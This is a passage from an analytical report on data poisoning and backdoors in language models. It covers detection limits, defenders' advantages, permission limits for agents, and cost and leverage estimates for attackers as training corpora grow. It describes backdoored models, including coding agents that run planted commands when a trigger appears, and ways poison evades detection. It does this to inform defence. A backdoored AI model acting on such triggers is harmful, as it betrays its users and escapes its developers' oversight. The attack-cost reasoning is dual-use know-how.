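Smaller amounts of poison were harder to find, probably in large part because they changed the model less. This helps defenders, because an attack weak enough to escape detection may also be too weak to do much harm.

Adding clean data also hid the poison much more than it weakened the attack in an experiment by Sun and colleagues. They retrained 12 of the models with the same 30 poisoned examples but with clean examples from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20. Eight of the attacks still succeeded at each size, but the method named the right task for only two models with 40 tasks and one with 100, down from eight with 20. Learning many clean tasks had changed the models in many places, and these changes pushed the poisoned task out of the top three. When the top ten tasks were checked, the method again named the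 right task for eight models at both sizes.

However, when the researchers widened the search to all 141 tasks in the original models, they wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because harmless fine-tuning also introduces recurring phrases. When they removed the target task from the list of candidates, the method classed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

This method is also unsuitable for poison planted in pretraining, because the base model it uses as a clean reference would already contain the backdoor.

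### The advantage of moving second

Souly and colleagues argue that publishing their results helps defenders more than attackers, partly because an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first. The developer can then inspect the dataset and the trained model, and adapt its methods to what it finds. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. It also argues that attackers gain little from knowing the exact number of documents needed, because their main difficulty has always been getting text into the training data.

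The advantage is greatest when a developer can connect the model to its data. If the developer recovers a trigger, an almost impossible search becomes easy, because it can find every document containing that string without judging which ones look suspicious. It can also block the string in users' inputs while it decides what to do about the model. For behaviours without a trigger, *AI Integrity* lists data attribution, which tries to trace a behaviour to the training examples responsible. The developer can also inspect archived documents using methods that did not exist when the attacker wrote the poisoned ones.

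Moving second helps defenders only if inspection finds poisoned documents, and the recall they need depends on how many the attacker can supply. A filter that misses more than a third of 250 documents can still be enough, but it needs near-perfect recall if the attacker can place thousands. Raising recall from 90% to 99% forces the attacker to supply ten times as many documents, as does raising it from 99% to 99.9%. Better filters therefore help defenders most if the attacker's main limit is access, as Anthropic says. A tenfold increase may not be much of an obstacle to an attacker who can easily produce and place more text.

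Developers can design filters around the documents they have already collected, but attackers can study any defences that become public and adapt to them before developers crawl the web again for later models. For this reason, Li and colleagues describe filtering as an arms race.

Finding poison late can also be expensive because, according to Graf and colleagues, dealing with it in pretraining data may require training the model again from scratch. Further clean training weakens some backdoors, but a developer that does not know the trigger cannot easily confirm that a backdoor is gone. The argument that defenders benefit from moving second is a good reason to publish research and keep records of training data, but a much weaker reason to expect that a developer will find a particular attack before releasing a model.

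### Limiting what an agent can do

Hu and colleagues also consider defences at the point where an agent acts. A backdoor that makes an agent run a command causes harm only if the agent's surroundings let the command take effect. The risk from one request is roughly

risk = P(trigger appears) × P(agent issues the command, given the trigger) × P(the command takes effect)

Corpus screening and model scanning aim to reduce the middle term. Limiting permissions reduces the last term, even if nobody has found the poison. If permissions blocked 99 of every 100 planted commands, the risk per request containing the ordinary-text trigger would fall from about 51% to about 0.5% for Hu and colleagues' largest agent.

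For example, an agent can work in an isolated environment without passwords or private files and connect only to approved addresses. The developer can require a person's approval before the agent installs software or changes anything outside its project. These limits also help when the problem comes from something other than web text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and downloaded model checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine. Microsoft recommends monitoring how models behave in use as well as checking them beforehand.

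Restrictions are hardest to apply when a task needs broad permissions. For example, an agent carrying out the setup requests that contained the ordinary-text trigger has legitimate reasons to download and run software. A person asked to approve an installation command during such a task may see nothing unusual about it. Restricting permissions also doesn't prevent gibberish, biased recommendations or false medical claims, because these do harm through text alone. If an agent writes insecure code, isolation protects the machine it works on, but the flaw remains in the finished program unless someone catches it in review.

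## Whether an attacker with a fixed budget gains as corpora grow

For simple backdoors, the experiments contradict the idea that an attack needs a fixed percentage of the training data. That idea is the main premise of the optimistic argument that an outsider who can plant only a limited amount of text must become less of a threat as corpora grow. The outsider doesn't necessarily gain from this growth, though, because a larger corpus can increase or reduce the resources an attack requires.

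### Leverage on a corpus of 33 trillion tokens

An attack's leverage is the number of tokens in the corpus divided by the number of poisoned tokens the attack needs. If an attack needs to poison 0.1% of the data, its leverage is 1,000 on a corpus of any size. If it needs the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, its leverage is about 29,000 on a corpus of 12 billion tokens and 619,000 on one of 260 billion.

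Current corpora are far larger. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2026 model V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. If 250 documents were still enough, leverage would be about 79 million, but no experiment has tested whether they would be. The corpus is about 127 times the largest that Souly and colleagues used, so even a slow rise in the required number of documents would matter over that range.

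The table starts from 250 documents in 260 billion tokens and extrapolates to 33 trillion tokens under different assumptions. The exponent γ describes how the required number of documents grows with corpus size.

| Assumption | Documents needed | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Constant count (γ = 0) | 250 | 79 million |
| γ = 0.13, the upper limit from fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | about 470 | 42 million |
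| γ = ½ | about 2,800 | 7 million |
| Each document's effect halves every 100 billion tokens | about 26,500 | 740,000 |
| Fixed percentage (γ = 1) | about 31,700 | 619,000 |

Leverage rises in every row but the last, but the attacker needs more documents than before in every row except the one with a constant count. With γ = ½, leverage is 11 times higher than on 260 billion tokens, but the attacker also needs 11 times as many documents. Higher leverage means that a smaller share of the corpus is enough, but the amount of text needed can still grow. An outsider who could get at most 1,000 documents into the corpus would succeed under the first two assumptions and fail under the other three.

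### What an attack costs

The attacker's cost depends on how many documents the attack needs, how many of the planted ones reach training, and how much it costs to plant each one:

cost = (documents needed ÷ share of planted documents that reach training) × cost of planting one

If an attack needs 250 documents and 10% of planted documents reach training, the attacker must plant 2,500, which would cost $250 at an assumed ten cents each. If the corpus then grew but the attack still needed 250 documents, and nothing else changed, the cost would stay at $250. The attack would become cheaper only if a larger share of planted documents reached training or each one cost less to plant.

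Graf and colleagues provide the best available figures for the share. At their survival rate of about 4% for comments already on a page, an attacker would need about 6,300 comments for 250 to survive. Counting pages without comments as attempts raises the number to about 190,000. Both numbers describe the same attack, and the extra attempts in the larger one are skipped pages, which cost almost nothing each. Because comments are so short, an attack would probably need more than 250 to survive.

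An attacker could control images for about 0.15 cents each per year by buying the expired domains that Carlini and colleagues priced. Placing text on other people's websites probably costs more. The cost per document may also rise in larger attacks, as the attacker runs out of poorly guarded sites and moderators notice a pattern. Doubling the number of documents needed could then more than double the cost.

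### Where the additional text comes from

Suppose a developer has a pool of web pages that pass its filters and trains on a random part of them. It could enlarge the corpus by using more of this pool, which would raise each planted document's chance of inclusion in proportion to the corpus size D. Since the number of documents needed grows as D^γ, the cost would change as

cost ∝ D^γ ÷ D = D^(γ−1)

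The developer could instead add text from sources that outsiders cannot reach. Planted documents would then have the same chance of inclusion as before, and the cost would change as D^γ. For a corpus ten times larger, the results are:

| Documents needed | Developer uses ten times as much of the same pool | Developer adds text that outsiders cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (γ = 0) | Cost falls to a tenth | Cost stays the same |
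| γ = ½ | Cost falls to about a third | Cost roughly triples |
| Fixed percentage (γ = 1) | Cost stays the same | Cost rises tenfold |

An attacker therefore gains from a developer's wider use of the open web whenever γ is below 1, even if clean text partly dilutes the poison. The attacker gains nothing when the added text comes from closed sources, and the gain stops growing once the developer uses every page in the pool.

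This distinction exposes a weakness in Souly and colleagues' argument that attacks become easier because a larger dataset offers proportionally more places to insert text. Extra places help only an attacker who doesn't already have enough, and the attacker in the example needs a few thousand, while a crawl of two billion pages contains about 68 million with comments. If the web doubled in size and developers kept the same share of it, a planted document would be as likely as before to reach the training data. Attacks would become cheaper if developers became less selective or if the new pages included sites where planting text is easier.

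Real corpora have probably grown in both ways. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek focused on adding multilingual text, which could help an attacker. In Graf and colleagues' test, the English filter removed about 60% of the pages that reached it. Without that filter, roughly 10% of planted comments would have survived instead of 4%, assuming the quality classifier passed pages in other languages at the same rate. The attacker would then need about 2,600 comments instead of 6,300. Graf and colleagues also warn that planted text can more easily make up a large share of the online text in a language with few written sources.

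However, DeepSeek also added selected scientific papers and technical reports, where an outsider would find it harder to place text. It also filtered out web pages that looked automatically generated or followed a template, which would hinder an attacker who mass-produced poisoned pages.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that Meta's training corpus grew from about 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2 to 15.6 trillion for Llama 3. About half of Llama 3's corpus, or 7.8 trillion tokens, was general knowledge, which is over four times the whole of Llama 2's corpus. Mathematics, reasoning and code made up about 42%. These categories don't separate sources open to outsiders from closed ones, so they can't be used to estimate how much more text outsiders could have contributed.

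Other kinds of growth affect an attacker as follows:

- **Synthetic text.** Text that a model writes from scratch gives outsiders no new place to plant documents. If the model rephrases web pages, several versions of one page could multiply a planted claim.
- **Licensed text.** Books and journals are hard for an outsider to alter. A licensed archive of forum posts offers no such protection, since anyone may have written in it.
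- **Repeated text.** Further passes over the same corpus admit no new documents, but they may lower the number an attacker needs.

A developer can also reduce the share of planted text that reaches training. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, and comparing successive crawls to find new comments. If these measures removed nine out of ten planted comments that would otherwise survive, the attacker would have to post about 63,000 comments instead of 6,300.

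The formula gives the cost of poisoning one model, but a single set of documents can enter several corpora. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all the documents in two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. An attacker who gets text into Common Crawl may therefore affect several developers' models for the same money. This advantage comes from the shared source and would exist even if no corpus grew.

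### Longer gaps between poisoned documents

If 250 documents are spread evenly through a training run, the average gap between them is 48 million tokens on a corpus of 12 billion tokens and 1 billion on a corpus of 260 billion. On 33 trillion tokens, the gap is 132 billion, which is over 40% of Pythia's pretraining text. Since the Hubble models forgot passages planted early in training, such long gaps are a serious objection to extrapolating from the 250-document result.

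The size of the effect depends on how forgetting proceeds. If a document's effect halves every 100 billion tokens, the attacker needs almost as many documents as under a fixed percentage. But Pythia's German backdoor faded roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates, which is much slower over a long run. Suppose that each tenfold increase in updates removes a tenth of a document's original effect. For documents spread evenly through a run of U updates, the average effect that remains at the end is about

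1 − 0.1 × (log₁₀ U − 0.43)

This is 54% for a run of 100,000 updates and 44% for a run of a million, so a run ten times longer would require only about 23% more poisoned documents. The rate of forgetting is an assumption, and Souly and colleagues observed the logarithmic pattern only over about 1,000 updates. Still, the comparison shows that longer gaps between poisoned documents would not necessarily force an attacker to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus.

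It is also unclear whether to measure the gap in tokens or in updates. With batches of 2.1 million tokens, as in Pythia's training, a gap of 132 billion tokens contains about 63,000 updates. With batches of 50 million tokens, it contains about 2,600, close to the 3,000 clean steps for which Souly and colleagues tracked the fading of Pythia's backdoors. Larger batches would give the model fewer updates in which to forget a poisoned document, but they would also reduce the document's influence on the update that includes it. An average-length poisoned document would make up 0.08% of a Pythia batch and 0.003% of the larger one. Nobody has measured how these effects balance on a corpus of trillions of tokens.

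### More text for a model of the same size

Developers often enlarge the corpus without enlarging the model. The attacker then doesn't benefit from the increase in model size that may have offset the dilution of poisoned documents in the compute-optimal experiments.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* includes a family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, whose developers had expanded the pretraining corpus from 7 to 18 trillion tokens. If the smallest model trained on the whole corpus, it saw 36,000 tokens per parameter, or 1,800 times the compute-optimal amount. Compared with compute-optimal training, this would multiply the number of documents an attacker needs by about 42 if γ = ½, but by less than three if γ = 0.13. The from-scratch experiments by Souly and colleagues stopped at 40 tokens per parameter, so they provide little basis for choosing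 between these values.

The objection applies less clearly to the largest models, because many of them use only some of their parameters for each token. According to ForkLog, V4-Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Its 33 trillion training tokens amount to about 21 per total parameter, which is very close to the compute-optimal ratio, but about 670 per active parameter. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues trained dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token, so their results cannot show which count determines how readily a model like V4-Pro learns from a few poisoned documents.

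### Whether attacks become easier and more damaging

Discussions of the 250-document result often combine three claims that have very different evidence behind them: that attacks do not get harder with scale, that they get easier, and that the expected damage grows.

There is good evidence that attacks do not get harder as corpora grow when the behaviour is simple and the trigger is rare, as with the gibberish attack and GPT-3.5-turbo's switch to German. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) says the 2025 International AI Safety Report treats the 250-document result as undermining the intuition that larger datasets dilute poison. This is fair for such attacks, but not for all planted text. A larger corpus weakened memorisation of planted passages in the Hubble experiment, and would probably weaken the effect of planted false medical claims too.

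Attacks get easier only if their cost falls, and a constant number of poisoned documents does not by itself lower the cost. Hu and colleagues provide the strongest pretraining evidence that attacks get easier. Their attack worked much better in larger models, and they expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. But the corpus in their main runs did not grow with the model.

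Fine-tuning gives a more literal example of clean data making an attack easier. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German to at most 4% of prompts with the trigger. With 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones, it did so for 72%. The closely related clean data reduced the number of poisoned examples needed, which amounts to a negative γ.

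Clean data can also make a backdoor easier to hide. Pallakonda and colleagues describe a narrow range in which there are enough poisoned examples to plant their hidden action but not so many that it is exposed. The range was 750 to 795 poisoned examples with their smallest clean dataset and 750 to 3,181 with their largest. A developer's data may contain suitable clean examples, but an outsider who plants text on the web cannot rely on this.

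Attacks may get easier in some conditions, especially if developers train larger models on more of the open web. No experiment has yet shown attacks getting easier as both the model and the corpus grew.

Expected damage depends on how people use a model as well as on how hard it is to poison:

expected damage = chance that a working backdoor reaches users × number of systems using the model × expected harm per system

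Expected damage could grow even if larger corpora made attacks harder. For example, if the number of systems grows tenfold while the chance of a working backdoor halves, expected damage rises fivefold.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, explains why a backdoor might be especially harmful in a widely used model. Systems that run the same compromised model share its hidden behaviour, so one message sent to all of them could make many fail together. If the agents can also alter backups, their owners may be unable to undo the damage. Each agent's permissions still limit what it can do.

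Matsuoka found no publicly documented attack, up to 5 August 2026, that had completed this whole sequence. The analysis combines mechanisms that researchers have mostly demonstrated separately, and it does not estimate how likely the combination is. It supports the claim that a successful backdoor could do more damage as agents spread and gain permissions, but provides no evidence that larger corpora make such a backdoor more likely.

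### What a fixed budget still limits

A weaker form of the optimistic argument survives. A large corpus doesn't guarantee that an outsider will fail, but a fixed budget limits how many backdoors the outsider can plant and how complex they can be. If the budget is B, planting a document costs c, a share s of planted documents reaches training, and each backdoor needs n documents, the outsider can plant about

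number of backdoors = (B × s) ÷ (c × n)

An outside attacker with $10,000 can plant 100,000 documents at an assumed cost of ten cents each. If 4% of them reach training, those 4,000 are enough for 16 backdoors that need 250 documents each, or for one that needs 2,500, but not for one that needs 50,000.

This limit matters because useful backdoors seem to need more poisoned documents than backdoors that produce gibberish. The successful coding-agent attack with an ordinary-text trigger used about 500,000 documents, which would cost $1.25 million on the same assumptions. A cheaper version may exist, because Hu and colleagues tested that trigger in their largest model with 250 documents, which failed, and with about 500,000, but no number in between.

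The poisoned documents must also get past filters and leave an effect that outlasts post-training. Graf and colleagues found some tension between these requirements. They used two formats to plant the same kind of company preference: labelled chat transcripts, which are easy to filter out, and plain text without labels. Before fine-tuning, both formats shifted the largest model's preference by 18 to 19 percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean data, the transcripts still had an effect of 2.6 points, which is small enough to be noise, and the plain text had none. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their poisoned documents in ordinary prose were harder to filter out than imitation transcripts and planted a much stronger backdoor. Attackers may therefore be able to do better on both requirements at once, which would let the same budget go further.

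A fixed budget also limits an attacker less when it is large. If 4% of the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles from 2024 reached a corpus, the corpus would contain 144,000 of them. That is fewer than the 500,000 documents in the coding-agent experiment but over 500 times the number in the gibberish attack. Because of deduplication, an organisation of that size would have to spend more on writing varied text to benefit fully from its volume.
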